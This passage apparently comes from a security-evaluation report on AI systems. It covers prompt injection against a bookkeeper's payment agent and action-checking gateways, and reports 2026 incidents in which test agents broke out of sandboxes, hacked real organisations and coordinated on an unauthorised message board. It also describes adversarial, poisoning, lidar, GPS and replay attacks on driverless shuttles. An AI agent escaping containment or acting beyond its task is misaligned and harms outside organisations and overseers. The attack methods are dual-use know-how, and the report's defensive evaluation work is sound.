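All eight types are parts of the AI system, so they do not include the firm's money. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues intend their method to supplement a conventional threat model, which should list the bank credentials. If it does, the analysis also covers the confused deputy; otherwise, the analysis stops at a manipulated output without examining what that output can do.

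### The action

Errico draws the boundary just before an agent's request takes effect. Errico's AARM specification describes systems that intercept each request, check it against the organisation's policies and the session's history, and then allow, block, modify or hold it, or ask a person. These systems also keep a tamper-evident record.

Some actions are always forbidden. For the bookkeeper's agent, that could be any transfer above a fixed sum. Whether other actions are allowed depends on context. The system could block a normally permitted transfer if the bookkeeper had asked only for a summary of the mail. It could allow a payment to a new supplier, which it would normally refuse, if she had named that supplier in her request. If a known supplier's account number had changed, it could hold the payment until somebody had telephoned the supplier.

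This is almost the reverse of the model perimeter. Errico treats the model, its memory, the documents it reads and the results its tools return as untrusted, and trusts the checking system, the policies and the computers they run on. Errico argues that people can inspect an action, which has a recipient and an amount, but nobody can reliably verify the reasoning that led to it. Under the criteria used for the shuttle's perimeter, Errico gives up on evaluating everything that can influence the agent and relies on a point that the firm controls.

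Uchibeke, whose company develops a check of this kind, tested one on payments. He took 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public prize contest and replayed them against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the configurations that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models sent money to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it. The check still let 25,370 payments through.

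The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a program that compares each recipient with a list will stop everyone who is not on it, provided the program works and the list is right. Uchibeke acknowledges that the result depends on a correctly configured policy. His attackers also talked to the agent directly, so the experiment does not measure injection by mail. In the strictest of those configurations, 79.4% of runs without the check produced a payment request, nearly always to the one permitted recipient. Uchibeke does not judge whether those payments were legitimate. If an injected instruction told the bookkeeper's agent to pay a real supplier twice, a list of recipients would not stop the second payment.

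An agent can cause harm without doing anything suspicious. In the scenario with the contract deadline, the agent marks an email as read, which is a routine action, and then omits a line from its summary. A perimeter that checks actions can do little to prevent this. It also works only if every action passes through the check. Errico concedes that a gateway between the agent and its tools does not cover shell commands or direct web requests, so the agents whose perimeter is hardest to draw are also the hardest to intercept. The specification does not cover flaws inside the tools or poisoned training data.

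| Perimeter | What is inside | Instruction hidden in an invoice | Misuse of the firm's bank access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The model's response to manipulated text | Measures how often it works | Not covered |
| Assets (Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues) | Eight types of AI asset | Traces it from the mail to the payment request | Covered if the conventional threat model lists the credentials |
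| Action (Errico) | The check, its policies and its records | Does not detect it, but can block the payment | Blocks payments that break a policy |

For an agent with access to money, the action perimeter should be the main defence, because it limits the loss whatever the cause. An asset analysis is the better way to determine what the policies must cover, while tests of the model roughly indicate how often the check will be needed. Evaluators can also count successful attacks at the action perimeter. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that plants attacks in email, chat and documents, inspects outgoing mail and transaction records to establish whether the harm occurred.

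Even the combination leaves some risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports the centre's advice that a language model may be the wrong choice where the remaining risk is too great. A scheme should therefore allow evaluators to conclude that the agent should not have the payment permission.

### Two false assumptions about test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had assumed that its *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But the sandbox relied on a shared internal service for software packages, which had its own internet connection,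 and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. Someone drawing a component diagram of the sandbox could easily have left the package service outside it.

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company wrongly believed the test environment had no internet access and had told the models so in their instructions. A misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open.

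Both are assumptions about the operational environment in the Common Criteria's sense. Evaluators should never accept an assumption like Anthropic's untested, since checking the connections before the first run would have disproved it. OpenAI's assumption had passed a test but failed later, when more capable agents worked at it for weeks.

The assumption that nobody will connect a product to an untrusted network relies on the people who run it, but an agent can make that connection itself. The perimeter should therefore include isolation, as an objective that evaluators test, and every service the sandbox shares with other systems. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion and says it now builds its controls so that one compromised service is not enough to give access to the internet.

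The incidents also show that effects can extend beyond any diagram of the system. One organisation in Anthropic's account was never a target, and the model had no information that it existed.

Neither case indicates how often a commercial agent would behave this way, because both companies had switched off safeguards that they apply to their public products. OpenAI later found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and harness, which is further evidence against certifying a model by itself. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and both reports come from companies describing their own failures, although METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the OpenAI agents on the same day.

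### Is the AI system a threat agent?

Threat agents for the bookkeeper's system would normally include fraudsters, dishonest suppliers and perhaps a disgruntled employee. Whether they should also include the software agent itself is disputed.

The first reason to list the AI agent itself as a threat agent is the July break-in, which involved no outside attacker and no employee who wanted it to happen. OpenAI describes the break-in as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The Common Criteria's definition of a threat agent already includes computer processes, and an AI agent with credentials and a command line has expertise, resources and opportunity. If the security target doesn't list the AI agent, the isolation objective has no threat to counter.

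Errico also describes a milder version, which he calls intent drift, that involves no break-in or injection. An agent asked to prepare for a client meeting looks up the account, reads the client's emails, notices a competitor's prices, and ends up accessing confidential strategy documents, with a plausible reason for each step.

The main objection to calling the model a threat agent is that the term implies intent. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the intruding agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Errico, who trusts models less than anyone else cited here, still says that they are not adversarial. A file that names the model as the threat could also draw attention away from human responsibility, since a person left Anthropic's connection open.

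Another objection is that a security objective can address an organisational policy instead of a threat. The firm could adopt a policy that the agent must stay within its task, and derive the isolation objective from that policy.

A threat agent matters to a scheme because of what it can do to an asset, so the argument from motive is weak. Stealing a database does the same harm even if the agent was trying to pass a test. The policy route is better, but it omits the information evaluators most need. A rule that the agent must stay in its sandbox does not specify how strong the sandbox has to be, which depends on how capable the agent is. A scheme should therefore list an AI system as a threat agent when it holds permissions that could harm an asset and can use them without a person approving each action. These criteria include the bookkeeper's agent but exclude the shuttle's perception model,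 which holds no credentials and chooses no tools.

If the scheme lists the agent, its entry would give its permissions, its abilities as measured in a stated version and, in place of a motive, the conditions under which it tends to leave its task. OpenAI's report suggests that one such condition may be a task the agent cannot solve. Of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another, so other agents, including copies of the same model, belong on the list as well.

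Evaluators could no longer count the model's good behaviour as a security measure. Training a model to refuse injected instructions would make attacks rarer, but a control outside the model would have to meet the security objective, so the perimeter would also include monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

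A sandbox's certificate could also lapse as soon as developers update the agent, even if the sandbox itself has not changed. Evaluators judge a sandbox against threat agents of a certain ability, and a new version of the model may exceed that ability.

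## Attacks on the machine-learning component

An attacker can target the shuttle's perception model only through its training data, the scenes its cameras capture or its outputs, because the model has no tools to misuse. PRISSMA classifies these attacks as poisoning, evasion, extraction or inference.

### The four classes

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues define each attack class by what the attacker does and when, and Bannour and colleagues add who might do it. The access and harmed asset listed in the table follow from those definitions.

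| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Access needed | Asset harmed | PRISSMA's threat agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Plants altered examples in the training data to corrupt the model | Before training or retraining | Some way to add or change training data | Integrity of the training data and the model | Rogue user at the developers' site, internet attacker |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong | In service | Control of something the sensors observe | Integrity of perception | Roadside attacker |
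| Extraction | Steals the model's parameters to reproduce its behaviour or obtain confidential information | After training | Queries to the model, or its file | Confidentiality of the model | Internet attacker, rogue station administrator |
| Inference (inversion) | Uses the model to recover sensitive information about its training data | After training | Queries to the model, or its file | Confidentiality of the training data | Internet attacker, rogue station administrator |

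Cassou-Mounat and colleagues had defined a rogue user as somebody with legitimate access to a vehicle, roadside or central station, which leaves out an annotator who relabels images at the training site. Bannour and colleagues covered this case by adding a rogue user in the developers' facilities. However, their threat agents for model extraction leave out a thief who takes the computer from a parked shuttle. Every shuttle carries a copy of the model, so the thief might copy the file without querying the model.

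*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of NIST, the US standards institute. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates attacks on generative AI, including prompt injection, from attacks on predictive AI such as the shuttle's perception model. All four PRISSMA classes appear in its index, but NIST draws their boundaries differently, in ways that matter to an evaluator.

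PRISSMA's definition of poisoning covers only training data. NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model, for instance before a developer downloads it. Bannour and colleagues' definition does not include this case, although their requirement to protect model building and deployment would cover it.

NIST divides inference attacks into three types. Membership inference determines whether a particular recording was in the training set, reconstruction recovers the content of a recording, and property inference reveals something about the training set as a whole, such as how much of it came from one district. A system could pass a test for one type and fail a test for another, so the claim that it "resists inference" is too vague to evaluate.

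NIST's index also contains energy-latency attacks, which make a model use more power or time. These fit none of PRISSMA's classes, because the model's answer may be correct but late. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h covers about four metres during a half-second delay. PRISSMA requires availability for perception but doesn't include these attacks in its list. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on the page where the index begins.

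### How a small change moves a decision

Evasion is a search problem. Let *x* be a camera image, *y* the correct label, *f* the model and *L* its loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ that does as much damage as possible within a budget ε:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues instead define the problem as a search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Both versions need a way to measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm measures the Euclidean distance, and the L0 norm counts how many pixels have changed. A faint pattern over the whole image is small under the L∞ norm and large under the L0 norm, while the reverse is true of a sticker.

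A linear model shows why faint changes can work. Suppose the shuttle detected pedestrians by multiplying each of the 10,000 pixel values in a 100-by-100 greyscale image by a weight, adding up the results, and reporting a pedestrian whenever the total was above zero. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The weights can be positive or negative, and their average size is 0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, which is less than three steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels.

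The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. On average, each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. An image that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model no longer detects the pedestrian.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel became lighter or darker, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.01 (0.0001 times the square root of 10,000). The attack moves the score a hundred times as far, although the two kinds of change look much the same to a person. A test with ordinary sensor noise therefore provides very little evidence of resistance to evasion.

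A sticker that covers 100 pixels and changes each by the full range from black to white also moves the score by up to 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1.0.

Real perception models are not linear, but Cassou-Mounat and colleagues report an influential explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly when they have many inputs. The *fast gradient sign method* applies this idea. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which indicates for each pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

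δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the best possible attack on the linear model, but only an approximation of the best attack on a deep network. Against deep networks, attackers usually do better with many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and trimming the total change back to the budget.

An untargeted attack tries to cause any wrong output, while a targeted attack tries to cause a specific one. Evaluators should count successes separately for each type, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 20 is an error, but reading a stop sign as a speed limit could send a shuttle into cross traffic.

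### Attacking a model from outside

An attacker with *white-box* access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker with *black-box* access can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues consider black-box access more realistic and describe several ways to attack with it.

The attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each pixel up and down in turn and comparing the model's confidence. That takes two queries per pixel, or 20,000 for a single gradient of the small image above, though some techniques need fewer. He can also train a substitute model on inputs labelled by the target. He then generates new inputs in the directions where the substitute's output changes fastest, gets the target's labels for them and retrains the substitute, repeating this until the two models behave alike. Finally, he prepares a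 white-box attack on the substitute and tries it on the target.

The last step depends on *transfer*, the tendency of an attack made for one model to work on another. In the linear example, the attacker chooses the direction of each change from his own model's weights. If the target's weights have the same sizes and agree in sign for three quarters of the pixels, then three quarters of the changes help him and one quarter hurt him, and the score still moves by 0.5. Even with 60% agreement it moves by 0.2, twenty times the typical effect of noise. Some agreement is likely because models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar evidence. In the early work that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues review, a fairly large share of attacks transferred even between networks with different settings and no shared training examples.

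None of the query methods works well against a shuttle. To query its model, an attacker would have to hold up an altered sign by the road and watch how the vehicle reacted, thousands of times, without being noticed. Preparing the attack on a publicly available sign-recognition model is much easier, although it may not transfer to the shuttle's model.

### Altered signs in front of real cars

A physical attack must work under more varied conditions than a digital one. The attacker controls the surface of a sign but not the rest of the image, and the same sticker must work at different distances, from different angles and in different light. One solution is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once. *Robust Physical Perturbations*, a 2018 method, did this and could make a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception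 for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025). The review also lists attacks on sign recognition that use lasers, shadows and a sticker on the camera. Newer variants include patches along a sign's edge in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) and an attack on signs' appearance in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Most of this work targets academic models. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), describes printed speed-limit signs that consistently deceived the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving. The alterations to the signs were meant to be hard for people to notice. In another test that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues cite, the cameras of older Tesla Model S and Model X cars misread signs altered with stickers and black tape. However, results from one make of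 car give little idea of how others would perform.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. They chose published attacks that hide a sign from the camera and had already transferred between academic models in the physical world. They prepared the patches on public models, then tested them with stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on four car models from leading US brands, which they do not identify.

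Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, public model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the gap, because Wang and colleagues first reproduced three of them under the original conditions and got success rates of 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

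The most worrying result is that some attacks worked every time on some commercial functions, despite the low average. One of these attacks had a reported transfer rate below 20% in its original paper. A scheme that certified sign recognition from average figures could therefore approve a vehicle that fails reliably against one particular sticker.

### Why a fooled classifier may not mean a fooled vehicle

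Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it, which probably explains much of the difference. Because the sign is stored this way, rather than discarded within about three seconds as in ordinary object tracking, a patch that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, while a patch that hides a stop sign has to work whenever the camera could detect the sign.

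Suppose the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*. The chance of hiding a real sign throughout the approach is p¹⁰, and the chance of making a false one appear at least once is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. With p = 0.9, hiding works 35% of the time and the false sign almost always appears. With p = 0.5, hiding works about once in a thousand approaches, but the false sign still appears 99.9% of the time. Consecutive video frames are not really independent, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect more than its size.

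When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results to account for this memory, some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access. In some cases, the success rates of hiding and appearing attacks differed by more than 93 percentage points. The success rate against a classifier can therefore badly overstate one danger and understate another.

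Their measurements show only whether the system recognises the sign, not whether a driverless vehicle would brake, and most cars on sale with this function leave the driving to a person. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon et al., 2024) describes further layers between perception and movement. A localisation system compares the vehicle's position with a digital map that can contain traffic signs, a planning system combines this with predictions about other road users, and a control system moves the steering and brakes. A shuttle on a fixed route could have every permanent stop sign stored in advance, so hiding one would achieve little. A false stop sign might still halt the shuttle if its software treated unexpected signs as part of temporary roadworks.

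These layers do not always protect the vehicle. Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into an oncoming lane. An attack that fools a classifier is a reason to test the complete vehicle, but classifier results alone cannot show whether the attack would succeed or fail against the vehicle. The vehicle test should also include patterns that the manufacturer has not seen. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that developers could tune a driving system to standardised test dummies without making it react properly to pedestrians in different clothing, and a developer could do the same with a published set of adversarial stickers.

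### Does it matter if somebody steals the model?

Bannour and colleagues want all four classes of attack considered but write that extraction and inference "should have lesser impact on the system security". For inference, this is reasonable if the concern is collisions. If an attacker recovers a face or a number plate from the training images, the developers have a serious privacy problem, but the shuttle still stops for pedestrians.

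Extraction is different because an attacker can use it to prepare an evasion attack. With an exact copy of the model, the attacker no longer depends on transfer, which Cassou-Mounat and colleagues consider the main factor in the success of attacks through a substitute model. The attacker can also test thousands of sticker designs on the copy, away from the shuttle. If the whole fleet uses the same model, a single theft would expose every shuttle.

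The number of queries the attacker would need depends on the model. For the linear example, 10,001 well-chosen queries that return exact scores would be enough to calculate all 10,000 weights and the constant term, because each answer provides one linear equation. A deep network is far harder to reconstruct this way, so the attacker has more reason to target the file on the vehicle's computer.

Wang and colleagues' results give mixed evidence on how much a stolen model helps an attacker. Attacks developed on public models mostly failed on the commercial cars, so access to the real model could plausibly help a lot. But the low success rates they calculated with white-box access indicate that a stolen classifier alone may not be enough to hide a sign, because the attacker still has to defeat the memory. An attacker who also stole the surrounding software could optimise the sticker against the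 whole processing chain. Wang and colleagues did not try the same attack on the same car with and without a copy of its model, so the size of the advantage remains unknown.

Retraining a model after it is stolen would not reliably protect it, because an attack developed on the old version can also work on the new one, just as attacks can transfer between separately trained models. By contrast, a stolen encryption key becomes useless once the operator replaces it.

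PRISSMA therefore rates extraction too leniently unless evaluators test evasion on the assumption that the attacker already has the model. If the shuttle withstands that test, stealing the model adds little danger. If evaluators allow only black-box attacks, their result depends on the secrecy of a file carried in every vehicle, and extraction deserves a high rating. Bannour and colleagues ask for "resilience to evasion attacks" without specifying which kind of test they mean. Elsewhere they require auditors to see proof of specific measures against "poisoning or extraction", which suggests that they did not consider extraction minor.

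### Finding poisoned images

Bannour and colleagues rely on security at the training site and during deployment to counter poisoning, with measures such as integrity checks, data set reviews and regression tests. The types of poisoning that NIST describes differ considerably in how hard they are for these measures to counter.

*Availability* poisoning makes the model worse in general, which a regression test should reveal. *Targeted* poisoning affects only chosen cases, such as people waiting at shuttle stops, so the test will reveal it only if it includes enough of those cases. *Backdoor* poisoning trains the model to react to a trigger. For example, the model might fail to detect anyone wearing a certain yellow badge but otherwise work normally, so a regression test without the badge would miss the problem. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker supplies altered images with correct labels,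 so a reviewer who only compares images with labels would approve them.

An integrity checksum can only show whether an image has changed since the developers stored it. The shuttles collect new recordings for retraining, so somebody who staged odd scenes along the route could get them into the training set without breaking into anything. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues' table of threats has a blank entry for a roadside attacker against field data collection, but that entry should include this attack.

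Neither PRISSMA paper specifies how much poisoned data a review must be able to detect. The poisoned share of the whole data set is a poor measure of the damage. Suppose the training set contains a million images and the annotator relabels 4,000 of them, or 0.4%. If only 5,000 images show people waiting at stops, and all 4,000 relabelled images are among them, he has corrupted 80% of the images the model can use to learn about these people.

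A reviewer who draws images at random from the whole set needs about 750 for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 4,000 relabelled images. If the attacker needs only 100 backdoor images, the reviewer has to draw about 30,000. If the reviewer draws only from the pictures of shuttle stops, two are enough for a 96% chance of including a relabelled one. Reviews should therefore sample each safety-relevant situation separately. This helps only if the reviewer recognises a poisoned image on sight, which is far from certain for clean-label and backdoor attacks.

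### Defences against evasion and their price

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues review the main defences, but mostly through early research. One of these defences, *defensive distillation*, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of on hard labels, which smooths its responses. Its developers reported that gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰ and that attacks became harder. But a tiny gradient only hides from the attacker which direction to take, and does not make the model's decisions any sounder. Cassou-Mounat and colleagues explain that attackers can get round hidden gradients by taking a small random step first or by working on a smoother substitute model. An evaluator who sees one attack fail should therefore try attacks that do not need the target's gradient before concluding that the model is robust.

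*Adversarial training* addresses the underlying weakness in the model. At each training step, the developers attack their own model and train it on both the altered and original images. Using a one-step gradient attack roughly doubles the computation, because each image needs an additional forward and backward pass through the network. A stronger ten-step attack increases the computation to about eleven times that of ordinary training. The finished model is no larger, so it runs just as fast in the vehicle.

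Making a model robust to attack may reduce its accuracy. In the linear example, suppose each pixel is on average 0.005 brighter or darker, in the direction of its weight, when a pedestrian is present. With weights of size 0.01, the 10,000 pixels together add 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5 to the score, which is useful evidence. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.01 can subtract 1.0, twice as much. A model that has to withstand this attack must ignore the evidence, and will miss some pedestrians that the ordinary model would have detected. Real networks can do better than this, but the conflict between robustness and accuracy remains. Vassilev and colleagues still count trade-offs between desirable properties, theoretical limits on robustness and the difficulty of evaluation among the field's main challenges.

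The protection from adversarial training is also specific to the attacks used. Training a model to resist changes of 0.01 per pixel does not train it to resist a sticker that completely changes 100 pixels. Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of trial attacks, but the proof also holds only for a stated kind and size of change.

Input checks are meant to clean the image before the model receives it. Some use a network trained to remove adversarial patterns, and others make the image look more like the training data. These checks can be added to a finished model, which makes them attractive for bought components. However, cleaning takes time on every frame and may erase small but important details, such as a child far down the road. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it when optimising the attack.

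Detectors raise an alarm when an image looks manipulated, without changing the image. They are usually models themselves, so an attacker can try to deceive the detector and the perception model together. They also raise false alarms. A camera that takes ten frames a second for ten hours produces 360,000 frames a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the shuttle would get 360 alarms a day, almost all of them with no attacker nearby. If each alarm triggered the brakes, passengers would soon demand that the detector be switched off. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row would reduce the number of alarms but slow the reaction to a real attack.

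Sign memory, which was probably not designed as a defence, has had a clearer effect on commercial cars than any of these defences. That favours checks outside the model, such as a map of permanent signs or agreement between different sensors. These checks also have limits, because sign memory preserves false stop signs as well as real ones, and maps do not show pedestrians.

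## Attacks that reach the AI through sensors, communications and suppliers

A map or a second sensor can help detect some of the perception model's mistakes, but an attacker can falsify the map or the sensor's readings too. An attacker can also change the shuttle's behaviour through its satellite receiver, radio messages or suppliers' software, without tampering with the model.

Cassou-Mounat and colleagues distinguish threat agents by the interfaces they can reach and the rights they hold. Their agents roughly match the routes as follows.

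| Route | Threat agent | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Roadside attacker | A position near the vehicle's path |
| Satellite positioning | Radio attacker | A transmitter within range of the receiver |
| Radio messages | Radio attacker or rogue station | A transmitter, plus a valid key to sign new messages |
| In-vehicle bus | Attacker on the internal network | A diagnostic port or a compromised component |
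| Supply | Internet attacker, rogue user or rogue administrator | An account at the developers' site, or control of software they download |

### How a laser pulse becomes an emergency stop

Lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its echo. Light reflected from an object ten metres away returns after about 67 billionths of a second. An attacker at the roadside can detect the lidar's pulses and fire back fake ones, choosing the delay to set the apparent distance. The attacks that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues reviewed used a light detector, a delay generator and a small laser with its driver.

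*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that blindly injecting false lidar points never produced an obstacle in Baidu Apollo, a driving software platform. A real car about seven metres ahead returned many more points and covered a much wider angle than the injected points did. Later attackers therefore arranged the false points deliberately. The attack in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) was designed to create a false vehicle five to eight metres ahead, which could make a fast-moving car brake hard.

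Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how each error passes through the driving software. Their lidar example can be followed with illustrative numbers for a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h:

1. The attacker injects points that resemble a car 20 metres ahead, moving slowly in the same direction at 2 metres per second.
2. The object detector reports a car, though not in every frame.
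3. If the software combines lidar with a camera, the false echoes outweigh the camera's failure to see anything.
4. The tracking software joins the detections into one continuous track and fills the gaps.
5. The prediction software extends the track into the future. The shuttle covers 8.3 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by 6.3 metres per second and would close in about three seconds.
6. The planner treats this as an imminent collision and orders hard braking.

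Placing a fake object directly in front of the vehicle would be simpler, but Zhang and colleagues consider objects closer than five metres difficult to fake against modern lidars and robust detectors. At medium range, the attacker can exploit the tracking and prediction that help the vehicle cope with missed detections. Even if the vehicle detects the fake object only intermittently, these functions keep track of it and predict a collision.

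These chains are expert judgements, not measurements. Two specialists drew each one independently and then settled their differences. The review leaves out driving systems in which a single model converts sensor data directly into steering, so it provides little evidence of how an error would spread in them.

False detections cause injuries even without an attacker. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a TechCrunch investigation of US workplace-safety data in which sudden braking was the most common cause of injury to people testing autonomous vehicles, often because the vehicle had detected debris that wasn't there. An attacker may only need to trigger a fault the vehicle already has, and the operator might not recognise this as an attack.

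### Blinding, jamming and mirrors

Blinding a sensor requires less precision than deceiving it. Researchers have blinded a driver-assistance camera with a laser and LED lamps, and attacked a Tesla's ultrasonic sensors with 40 and 50 kHz signals from a hobbyist circuit board. The radar attack on the same model required laboratory signal generators and a frequency multiplier that reached 75 to 110 GHz. PRISSMA's single category of roadside attacker therefore covers attackers with very different budgets.

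Lidar attacks can also hide real objects from the sensor. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) cites earlier work that removed almost all lidar points across an 80-degree horizontal angle. Ten metres from the sensor, that sector is about 17 metres wide, enough to cover an ordinary street.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) showed that attackers can fool lidar without electronics, using flat mirrors to add phantom obstacles and hide real ones. If a beam hits a mirror ten metres away and bounces to a wall five metres from the mirror, the lidar registers a point 15 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. Controlled real-world experiments confirmed the effect, which also disrupted object detection and caused hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware, another driving software platform.

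Mirrors undermine one of the usual defences against laser attacks on lidar. A lidar that fires at random intervals can reject pulses that arrive at the wrong time, which makes an attacker's laser easier to detect. But a mirror reflects the lidar's own pulses, so their timing does not reveal the attack.

### False positions from the sky

An attacker can jam satellite positioning by drowning out its radio signal, or spoof it by transmitting an imitation that gives the wrong position or time. Robotaxis in Abu Dhabi faced both in March 2026, during the Iran war, when satellite navigation failed or showed false locations in at least seven countries. The National's *How Abu Dhabi's autonomous taxis navigate GPS glitches to ensure safe travels* (2026) reports that Autogo began commercial service there on 13 March. According to Autogo's parent company, the vehicles compare satellite positions with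 camera and lidar data and discard any false signal.

The claim is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. The National's reporter took one ride, during which the safety officer never touched the steering wheel, and the company gave no figures for positioning errors. The article also doesn't suggest that anyone was targeting the taxis.

An attacker could shift a vehicle's satellite position slowly to avoid detection. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2017), from the European telecommunications standards body, lists two countermeasures. One is dead reckoning, which estimates position from the vehicle's own motion, and the other is monitoring for unusual changes in the satellite position. Both should catch a sudden jump of 100 metres. But motion sensors drift, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement.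 If it tolerates 20 centimetres per second, an attacker who shifts the position by 15 centimetres per second stays within that limit and moves it three metres, about the width of a lane, in 20 seconds.

Matching lidar data to a map should reveal that error, but lidar can also be spoofed. *SLAMSpoof* reports the first real-world spoofing attack on a robot's lidar-based positioning during long-distance travel. To defeat both systems, an attacker would have to spoof the satellite signals and the lidar together and make the two false positions agree, which is much harder than spoofing either one.

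In PRISSMA, Bannour and colleagues exclude inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, from their entry on sensors and give them no entry of their own. This leaves a gap, because dead reckoning relies on these sensors when the satellite signal is wrong.

### Does a second sensor help?

Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. Of the six sensor studies that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues summarise, four recommend fusion or redundancy. Zhang and colleagues' analysis supports this advice, because a false lidar reading reaches the planner only if it dominates the combined result.

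The protection fusion gives depends on the rule for resolving disagreements between sensors. Suppose an attack on the lidar succeeds half the time and the camera works normally. If the shuttle brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, a false obstacle stops it half the time, but the attack can never hide a real one. If both sensors have to agree, the false obstacle never stops the shuttle, but the attack hides a real pedestrian half the time. Real software weighs the evidence instead of taking a simple vote, but its designers still have to balance false stops against missed obstacles.

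For a passenger shuttle, hitting a pedestrian is worse than stopping for nothing, so the designers should favour the first rule. Fusion then protects well against attacks that hide objects, but much less well against attacks that halt the service. An attacker who wants to block a road with stationary shuttles may still only need to fool one sensor.

The calculation also assumes that the other sensor works. Fog can weaken the camera and the lidar together, and an attacker can wait for it. A mirror that misleads the lidar may also mislead the camera, which records a reflection of the same scene. Fusion still helps, because it forces the attacker to overcome more equipment under more conditions. But evaluators should test it with one sensor attacked while another is degraded, as well as with each sensor attacked in turn.

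### Replayed messages and invented vehicles

Cryptography works well against radio attackers who have no valid key. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) tested messages between aerial vehicles, with and without authentication. At 50 vehicles per square kilometre, the authenticated system rejected all 161,082 replayed messages, while the unauthenticated version accepted 159,170. The results for spoofed messages were similar. Road traffic differs from air traffic, but the comparison gives a good idea of what authentication can achieve against technically invalid messages.

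A signature alone does not stop a replay, because a recorded message still carries its valid signature. Checking for duplicates helps only if the receiver also received the original. An attacker could record an accident warning at one junction and send it a second later to a shuttle that had been out of range. The shuttle would have to detect that the warning came from too far away. Older messages should fail the timestamp check, but the shuttle gets its time from satellites, and an attacker who can set its clock back by ten minutes can make a ten-minute-old warning appear current.

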